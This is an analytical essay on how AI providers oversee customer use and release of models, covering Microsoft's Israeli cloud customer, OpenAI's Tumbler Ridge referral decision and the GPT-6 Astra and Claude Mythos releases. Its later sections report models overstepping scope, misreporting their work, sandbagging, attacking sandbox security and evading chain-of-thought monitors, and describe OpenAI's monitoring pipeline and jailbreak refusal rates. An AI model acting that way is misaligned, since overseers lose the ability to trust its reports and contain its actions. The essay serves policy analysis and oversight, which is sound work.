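How much a provider can check depends mostly on whose computers run the software and who may look at the data. The table compares four common arrangements. The second is an API, where a customer's software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers.

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What it can stop | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app | Conversations and account details, within its privacy rules | A reply, a function or a whole account | The user's real purpose, or a banned user's new account |
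| An API | Requests and outputs, unless it has agreed to monitor less | A request or the customer's access | Who the end users are and what they do with the output |
| A customer's private area in the provider's cloud | Bills, storage volumes, locations and services used, but not files if it keeps its privacy promise | A service or the whole subscription | What the files contain and whether copies exist elsewhere |
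| Downloadable weights | At most, who downloaded the model | Updates and support, or further use if it wins in court | Almost everything that happens after the download |

A provider can monitor use most easily in its own app. Microsoft's *Policies* for consumer products such as Xbox and Teams mention reviewing content and conduct, and chat companies also review individual accounts, though this has its own difficulties. With an API, what the provider can see depends on the contract. Microsoft's code of conduct refers to customers it has approved for modified filtering or abuse monitoring, and a defence ministry is likely to ask for such an exception.

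Microsoft saw little of what happened in the private cloud, but it could still act because it ran the data centre. It also didn't need proof that would satisfy a court, because its AI code lets it withdraw access at its "sole discretion". Anthropic had no such power over the Claude models the Pentagon had deployed.

A provider that releases a model's weights for download has little beyond its licence to control how the model is used. Meta, for example, released Llama 4 for download in April 2025. The model's acceptable use policy forbids uses that risk death or injury, including those related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

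If an intelligence agency translated intercepted calls with Llama 4 on its own machines, Meta would have to find out, most likely from a leak, before it could enforce its licence. It would then have to prove that the agency was using Llama rather than a similar model, although the agency would hold all the logs. It would also need a court willing to hear a claim against a foreign intelligence service. If Meta won, the judge could order the agency to delete its copies, but nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had. The licence is more useful against a software company that sells a product built on Llama, because outsiders can test the product and the company has customers and investors who would dislike a lawsuit.

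### The case for leaving customers' files closed

Hospitals, law firms and newspapers also keep confidential files in the cloud. If a provider opened a customer's files after every serious accusation, a government could find out a newspaper's sources by arranging an accusation against it. A provider that routinely reads files can also come under legal pressure to hand over what it finds. In this case, the files reportedly held private conversations of Palestinians who had not agreed to be recorded, and Microsoft's investigators would themselves have had to listen to those conversations to check the allegation directly.

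These are good reasons not to read customers' files routinely. They are weaker once there is solid evidence against a particular customer, because the provider can ask that customer to explain itself or lose the service. Microsoft took a step in this direction by giving the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The summary doesn't mention how the ministry responded.

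Providers can also use metadata, which is information about how a service is used rather than the content itself. If an intelligence agency's storage grew tenfold in a year while it bought translation in bulk, a provider could require a manager to ask why before selling the agency more. But a telephone company that archives its customer service calls might produce the same pattern, so metadata can give a provider reason to ask about a customer's activity but can't establish what the customer is doing.

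A provider vets a customer before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power but no customer files to inspect. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) argued that years of reports by the UN, the media and human rights groups gave Microsoft ample reason to check Israeli authorities more strictly. A careful reviewer in 2021 would at least have asked Unit 8200 whose voices were on the audio. The unit might have lied, or started with harmless files and added the calls later.

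An audit right would deal with changes after the contract is signed. The contract could let an independent inspector with a security clearance examine a sample of the customer's files and tell the provider only whether the use complied. Microsoft's AI code of conduct contains no such right. An audit right is probably the best of the partial solutions, and the hardest to get an intelligence service to accept, since it could choose another cloud provider. EFF, a US digital rights group, welcomed Microsoft's decision but said that neither Google nor Amazon had replied substantively to its questions about their own human rights promises. The first provider to insist on audits will mainly lose business unless the other large providers do the same or a law requires it.

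### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft has mostly worked on vetting and on getting information from its staff. On 5 November 2025 it told employees about Trusted Technology Review, a new channel for anonymously raising concerns about how the company develops or deploys its technology (Microsoft, *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)*, 2025). In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, according to The Decoder, which cited the Israeli newspaper Globes. Several other managers reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary.

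Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026 without changing its factual findings. It promised stricter reviews before national security contracts and periodic reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change. It is also reconsidering how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances, which could matter a great deal because a clearance may prevent an employee in Tel Aviv from telling headquarters what a customer is doing. None of the promised steps would let Microsoft see more of a customer's content.

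In December 2025 a shareholder proposal for a public report on how well Microsoft detects customer misuse won 26.34% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. The board had opposed it, citing its existing programme and outside evaluations, as quoted in The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). The investors behind it have resubmitted it for the annual meeting on 8 December 2026, and AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that the board again recommends a vote against it.

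*Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice in support of the new proposal, criticizes the June summary for setting no deadlines and leaving open whether the military used the data to choose targets. It also says that Microsoft's 2025 firing of four workers who had taken part in protests over Gaza may deter others from reporting problems. Disrupting an office is different from filing a report, but employees deciding whether to trust the new reporting route may not be sure Microsoft sees it that way. Microsoft needs their trust because they may know things about a customer that the company's business records don't contain.

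A similar doubt has already come up in the United States. According to the new proposal, published by IPJC (2026), employees have filed internal ethics reports about how the US immigration police, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, uses Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has responded that it does "not believe" the agency is using the cloud for mass surveillance.

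## The Tumbler Ridge account: when a banned user is reported to police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user of its chatbot, ChatGPT, over conversations about gun violence, but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account holder, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, and then herself. Microsoft couldn't read what its Israeli customer stored, but OpenAI's staff had read this user's messages and had to decide whether a breach of the usage policy was also a reason to call the police.

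### What OpenAI knew and did

OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), set out the main facts, which are undisputed, in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered a ban and a referral to police. They closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted its investigators after the shootings, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

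What happened inside the company is disputed. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that victims' families and others suing OpenAI say two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia, also suing, alleges that the company's leaders did not act on the staff's recommendation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has tested these claims. They and OpenAI's account could both be true, because a conversation can frighten reviewers without meeting a written threshold.

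O'Leary admitted that Van Rootselaar had got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) describes two investigations by the magazine Mother Jones into her conversations with ChatGPT. According to the magazine, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made, discussed a classroom shooting in vivid terms, and advised her on avoiding OpenAI's safeguards.

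OpenAI's lawyers argue that Van Rootselaar's messages revealed little. By their count, reported by Infobae, her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These figures run past June, so they must include use after the ban. US prosecutors, who have charged a man in Washington State with conspiring in the attack, allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations on another platform from November onward. If so, OpenAI had its clearest warning months before the most detailed planning, which took place on a platform it couldn't see.

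### From a flag to a ban

ChatGPT is a consumer product, so OpenAI can enforce its usage policy by looking at what people type. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process, which starts with software that scans messages and behaviour for signs of a violation. Some of these tools are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "violent threat". Others compare files with known illegal material or search for blocked terms. Users can also report one another, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

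A trained reviewer then reads the flagged message with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. The context matters because a novelist and a would-be killer might type the same sentence. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or send the case to someone else for closer review.

If there is a violation, OpenAI can warn the user, limit what the account can do, or close it. It considers how serious the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. When it bans someone, it also aims to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones, which failed with Van Rootselaar. The user can appeal.

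OpenAI decides whether to report a user to the police separately from whether to ban them. It can ban a user once it establishes that they broke its rules, but to report them it has to predict what they will do offline. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts if the case is difficult. People at OpenAI make the decision, rather than a model contacting the police on its own, and it is separate from any report that a developer owes to an AI regulator.

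The decisions to ban a user and to report them to police can conflict. An immediate ban denies a dangerous person the model's help, but it also ends the conversation in which they might have mentioned a date or a place. If the company bans them without telling the police, nobody is monitoring them.

Police who want the content of a user's conversations have to request it. OpenAI's policy on government data requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires US authorities to get a warrant or its equivalent first, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Police outside the US can sometimes use their own country's legal process, and otherwise have to go through a treaty or another arrangement between governments.

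### The referral test then and now

In 2025 OpenAI referred a user to police only if the case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to its statement in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). A risk is credible if the person might really act, and imminent if they might do so soon. A user who writes that he will take his father's rifle to a named shopping centre on Saturday meets both conditions. Someone who describes shootings for several days without naming a place or a date could easily fail the second, and Van Rootselaar's messages, as the Wall Street Journal described them, seem to fit this case.

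The later test, in OpenAI's April post, has almost the same wording and still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But reviewers may now find such a risk even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under this test if it discovered the account today.

The company had begun consulting experts on the new criteria several months before her letter, so it seems to have changed its criteria after the June ban but before the shooting. Nothing in the letter suggests that anyone reviewed the accounts banned under the old criteria. A review would have been sensible, because a person the new criteria would cover was still using the product.

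In an earlier public version of the rule, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat. The April post says "we notify law enforcement". This is a firmer promise on paper, but reviewers still have to decide what counts as imminent and credible, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the same conversation.

### Why a looser test reports so many harmless people

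Very few people plan a mass killing, so even an accurate test will mostly pick out people who don't. This is the base-rate problem, and a short calculation shows how large it can be. **All the inputs below are invented.**

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in a year and 100 of them are planning an attack and discuss it in their chats. The software flags 95 of these 100. It also flags 1% of everyone else, or about a million people, including crime writers, history students and people who are furious with their boss. Reviewers then apply one of two referral tests:

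- Under the strict test, they refer 50 of the 95 real threats and one in every 1,000 of the harmless people flagged.
- Under the looser test, they refer 90 of the 95 real threats and one in every 50 of the harmless people flagged.

| Result in the invented example | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats reported | 50 | 90 |
| Real threats missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless users reported | 1,000 | 20,000 |
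| Harmless users reported for each real threat | 20 | about 222 |

The last row is the number of harmless users reported divided by the number of real threats reported, so for the looser test it is 20,000 ÷ 90 ≈ 222. Although reviewers applying that test clear 98% of the harmless people whose messages set off an alarm, more than 99% of their reports concern someone who wasn't going to attack anyone.

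For a company thinking of lowering its threshold, the extra reports matter most. Moving from the strict test to the looser one catches 40 more real threats and reports 19,000 more harmless people, or 475 for each additional threat. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the police do with the reports. A quick check of police records burdens the person reported much less than a home visit from officers.

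The result also depends heavily on the number of real threats, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, all else equal, the looser test would report about 22 harmless users for each real threat. OpenAI could inform the debate much better by publishing how many accounts it refers to police and what the police found, but neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post gives these figures.

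Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. If anyone at OpenAI did reason this way, the number was plausible but the conclusion was hasty. The base rate describes flagged accounts as a whole, and this account was already far from typical if a dozen employees really did argue about it. OpenAI could have reported the few accounts that most alarmed its staff without reporting every user who wrote about guns.

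### Whether to lower the threshold

The simplest argument for a lower threshold is that failing to report a dangerous user can do far more harm than reporting a harmless one. Police visits can frighten and humiliate people, but most people would accept many unnecessary visits to prevent the murder of a classroom of children. In its lawsuit, British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*.

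Another report to the police might not have prevented the attack. They already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. Accounts conflict on whether she used one of those guns in the attack.

But the same history supports the best argument for reporting. OpenAI had seen the messages, the police knew about the guns and the mental health crises, and neither had the other's information. A conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer in California could look much worse to an officer who has been inside the house. A relative has said that the police returned the guns only about a month before the attack. If so, a report in June 2025 would have been on file when they decided to return them.

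OpenAI's main argument against over-reporting is that wrongful reports cause harm. In February it told Global News that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026). A visit by armed officers can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Futurism raises the problem of "swatting", where a prankster types threats while pretending to be someone else so that police raid that person's home. A careful reviewer would look for signs of this, but a low threshold for reporting makes the prank more likely to succeed.

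Privacy is a separate objection because it applies even if the police never visit the user. Every referral gives the police a user's private conversation, or at least a name and a reason for suspicion, and the user has usually committed no crime. The police may keep the record for years. Supporters can reply that the user has already lost some privacy because the company is reading the messages. That is true, but disclosure to the police carries a greater risk for the user, since the police can arrest people and the company can only close an account.

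A low threshold for reporting might also stop people from seeking help. A teenager who would tell only a chatbot about her violent thoughts may keep them to herself if she expects the company to call the police. However, patients in California still go to therapy, even though therapists there have a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. The comparison is imperfect, since a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask another question before deciding what to do, while a reviewer sees only text. A determined attacker can also switch to a downloadable model that nobody monitors, so a low threshold may mostly deter people who wanted help.

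These objections are stronger against sending police to a user's home than against reviewing a worrying account more closely. OpenAI already has milder options. It may notify parents if a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. These options would be of limited use in a case like Van Rootselaar's, since a relative might be the intended victim.

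A reasonable compromise would be to refer more cases but send less information with each one. The provider could give a specialist police unit a name and a short reason, and the unit could check for weapons and earlier police contact before seeking the conversation or visiting anyone. Harmless people would still end up in police records, so the police would need to delete reports that revealed no threat. This seems better than either waiting until a user names a target and date or sending officers to thousands of homes.

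### What has changed in Canada

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised that the company would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, point distressed users to local services, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. OpenAI also promised to keep working with the Canadian government on its referral criteria. YouTube and Roblox, which Van Rootselaar had also used, told Global News that they had removed content or accounts associated with her after the attack. These removals did not set new rules on when to call the police.

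The promises to Canada are voluntary. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urged the federal government to bring consumer chatbots under a law on online harms. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors could hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology. When she left office in November, she was still calling on the incoming government to press Ottawa for those changes and to continue the province's lawsuit.

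Mondaq's *Canada's OpenAI Findings* reports that the federal privacy regulator and three provincial ones concluded in May that OpenAI had failed to meet consent and transparency requirements when it developed and ran ChatGPT. British Columbia's privacy commissioner then opened an investigation into how ChatGPT had used personal information in its replies to Van Rootselaar, and ordered OpenAI in September to produce documents. The company has challenged that order in court, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A law requiring providers to report users would therefore need to specify exactly what they may disclose, or companies would risk violating privacy law by complying.

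In California, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is handling 41 lawsuits over the shooting. OpenAI asked her in November to dismiss them. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. It also argued that it did not owe a psychotherapist's duty to protect others, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist.

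On 3 December Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the conversations and ordered most of them made public. She allowed only narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested, covering material such as operational advice on weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal them. The largely unredacted complaints are due on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), while the two sides negotiate over what to remove from the full chat logs. These documents should make it easier to judge whether the June messages fell short of the old test. On 17 December Corley will hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia, where any damages would probably be much smaller.

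## GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5: limits set before release

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar in response to messages she had already typed. A developer can also set limits before anyone outside the company uses a model, by testing what the model can do and deciding who can use which functions. OpenAI did this in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the highest danger level in its rules. Anthropic made similar decisions about its Mythos models. Each company wrote the rules it applied and can change them.

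### From a test result to a restriction

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is roughly a model's ability to speed up AI research.

The company first defines a capability threshold, a level of ability that would be dangerous without extra protection. It then tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, the framework requires certain safeguards, some of them during development. Finally, management judges whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model, and to which customers. For example, if a model can break into well-defended networks, the company may train it to refuse such work for the public and allow it only for vetted security firms.

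Both of OpenAI's cyber thresholds refer to "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI applies the lower threshold, High, to a model that can develop a working remote zero-day exploit against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the upper threshold, Critical, in two ways. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

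Nobody can read these conditions off a test score. If a model breaks into a browser and an operating system but fails against a bank's servers, someone has to decide whether two successes count as "many". OpenAI has sometimes settled such doubts by assuming the worst. In 2025 it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards.)

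### How Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which it was still developing. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls on isolation, network access and protection of the weights. Acting before it had proof was sensible, because the proof took more than three weeks to gather and the model could have done harm in the meantime.

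OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also had it target a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

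OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The examples it published cover only a few systems, while the threshold requires "many", so the company seems to have chosen a higher rating than those examples strictly support. The rating burdens OpenAI with stricter safeguards and delay, so the decision is some evidence against the suspicion that developers will always be lenient when they assess their own models.

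But in the same post OpenAI said that its new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it would release Astra soon. It published the detailed results in the system card on 3 September, the day the release began. An outside expert who disagreed about the safeguards therefore had two days to object before the release, without seeing those results. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reported that a limited set of customers got the model on the first day and that others were to follow within days.

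### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI planned for two dangers. A criminal might use Astra to attack someone, or Astra might attack someone on its own initiative.

OpenAI's first defense against criminals was to have the public version of Astra refuse advanced cyber requests. When OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

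That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of failing, the chance of eight failures in a row would be 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.49, so the attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why OpenAI also runs classifiers on the traffic and looks for abuse afterwards. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

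OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work, and planned to add more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A firm that looks for flaws in hospital software may need help that the public version refuses to give, and would then have to apply for access and wait.

The safeguards may also affect customers who don't do security work. OpenAI warned that its checks could interrupt legitimate tasks, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but through the API the task stops, so a company that has Astra reconcile its accounts overnight might find the work unfinished in the morning.

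Staged access can also apply to a whole model. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small group of trusted partners. The US government had asked for the limited preview, and OpenAI told it who the partners were.

OpenAI used training and monitoring against the second danger. It built "honeypot" tests, in which a model facing a very hard cyber task can cheat by attacking the security systems around it. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned in a 9 September note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One reason is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently.

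The caution was justified. On 28 September the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

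OpenAI's monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. The company found that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. The test conditions were artificial, but Astra's greater ability made it harder to monitor, and a more capable model needs closer monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that progress in intelligence "does not guarantee progress in alignment", according to Bensinger.

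### One model under two names

OpenAI sells Astra under one name and varies what each account may do, while Anthropic has used separate names. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first model of this class, Mythos Preview, to a small set of cybersecurity partners. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic didn't plan to sell it generally because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. In June, Anthropic released a single model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is for general customers and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for approved customers.

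Separate names make it easier to write a contract or interpret a test, because everyone knows which safeguards were supposed to be on. By contrast, two customers who both use "Astra" may get different answers to the same question. OpenAI's method does allow finer adjustment, though, such as stricter refusals for one suspicious account. Both methods leave the dangerous ability in the public version, so someone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets much of what Mythos offers.

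In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true because the threshold concerns novel weapons, and a hostile state's laboratory might work faster with the model's help and still be unable to invent one. But a minister who heard only that the model was below the threshold would be much more reassured than one who read the full document.

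### A model held back, and its successor

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. The model sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

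The model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain said the balance between persistence and staying in scope was hard to get right, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. For example, if an airline rejects a user's card while an agent is booking a flight, a lazy agent gives up, while an overly persistent one looks through the user's files for another card. Training against one fault can easily make the other worse.

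OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it reached a capability threshold. The company had already released a model rated Critical, so another Critical rating would not have stopped this release. OpenAI had written in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Holding the model back was probably right, but the press reports give no score or written rule that it failed, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

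OpenAI kept working on the same base model and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The AI commentator thezvi quotes the new system card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The table compares OpenAI's findings on the two released versions.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber rating | Critical | Critical |
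| AI self-improvement rating | Below High | High, the first for a released OpenAI model |
| Most alignment tests | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Similar to GPT-6 Astra |
| Reports on its own work | The baseline for the newer model | More likely to leave out known obstacles |
| Evading chain-of-thought monitors | Sometimes possible when told to try | Better at it in some tests |
| Version with fewer cyber refusals | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue | At launch, only users separately approved for Daybreak Red |

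OpenAI also found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted what they refuse. It expanded its monitoring and strengthened the containment of internal training and testing.

These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how far OpenAI had fixed GPT-6.1's problems. The result on obstacles is the most worrying. An agent that can't get a program to run might deliver it without mentioning the error, and GPT-6.1's inaccurate accounts of its work were one reason OpenAI had held it back. The fault may be milder in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6.1, but on this measure OpenAI released a worse model than the one it had released in September.

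GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. thezvi argues that similar test scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming less informative. On biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects the model recognised some of the tests and held back, though differences between the tests could also explain the gap. If thezvi is right, this is a serious problem for any safety framework, because a model that hides an ability won't trigger the safeguards meant for that ability.

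### Internal use before release

A High rating for self-improvement matters most inside OpenAI. A model that assists with research could alter test results or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment, and they might then rely on the false result when they train the next model. This could happen even if OpenAI never released the model.

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internal deployment. Its monitoring then concentrated on internal use and the largest training runs, and didn't cover every training run or other task in which a model used tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month. By September OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, and then restricted its internal use for a period.

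Under the system OpenAI described in August, detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

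The 30-minute rule is good if people follow it. In the 20 September incident that led to another training pause, the monitors alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Outsiders usually learn about internal use late, if at all. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release. An early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and to submit summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". The law sets no minimum standard for managing those risks and gives developers great discretion over what the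 summaries include.

Two papers from April 2026 try to fill that gap. Delaney and colleagues propose a report organised around two threats: a model that misbehaves by itself, and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each threat, the company would report on means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, the means are its abilities, the evidence of motive includes honeypot tests and past misconduct, and the opportunity depends on its permissions and how closely people watch it. The company would send the part about employees to regulators confidentially, because describing the defences could help a thief.

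*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead lists questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They include how long models work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Another question is which internal uses the company prohibits, and the answer would amount to a usage policy for the developer's own staff.

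Companies may object that the answers would reveal research plans or provoke rivals into moving faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. This seems workable, since OpenAI has already published its monitoring costs and the results of its evasion tests without obvious harm.

The three-month schedule is a bigger problem than confidentiality because regulators could receive their first summary about a model after the public had it. Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the start of its release, and Mythos Preview's six weeks were also shorter than the gap between summaries. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. If those reports also answered the questions from Charnock and colleagues,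 a regulator would learn something useful while the company could still change its plans.

### Who can change the rule

SB 53 requires developers to follow their published safety plans. But developers write these plans themselves, so they can make compliance easier by writing weaker ones.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies more on safety roadmaps and published risk reports. Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, became available inside the company on the day the policy took effect, though nothing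 shows that one event caused the other.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. Withdrawing a promise publicly is also more honest than leaving it in place and breaking it when it becomes hard to keep.

A company is most tempted to skimp on safety in a close race, so the exception applies when a pause is most likely to be needed. Any developer can believe that a rival is close behind, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

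OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that one company can hold back alone. It paused parts of its training in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the next month, although Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But the August pause lasted only weeks and came after a public scandal, so it is little evidence of whether a company would stop for a year.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but should not have been the one to make it. A company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and even if OpenAI stays careful, competitors that are further behind may not. Jackson wants a regulatory framework in which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

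This is the best answer to the conflict of interest, but a government with a veto over releases could use it to settle other disputes with developers. The Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from much of its business after a disagreement over a contract. The law would have to let officials block a release only on safety grounds and give developers a quick appeal.

A smaller reform would help in the meantime. A company could still loosen its framework, but the looser rule would apply only to models it had not begun to train. This would let it correct a bad threshold without exempting a model that was about to cross it.

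## OpenAI's test agents and the breach of Hugging Face

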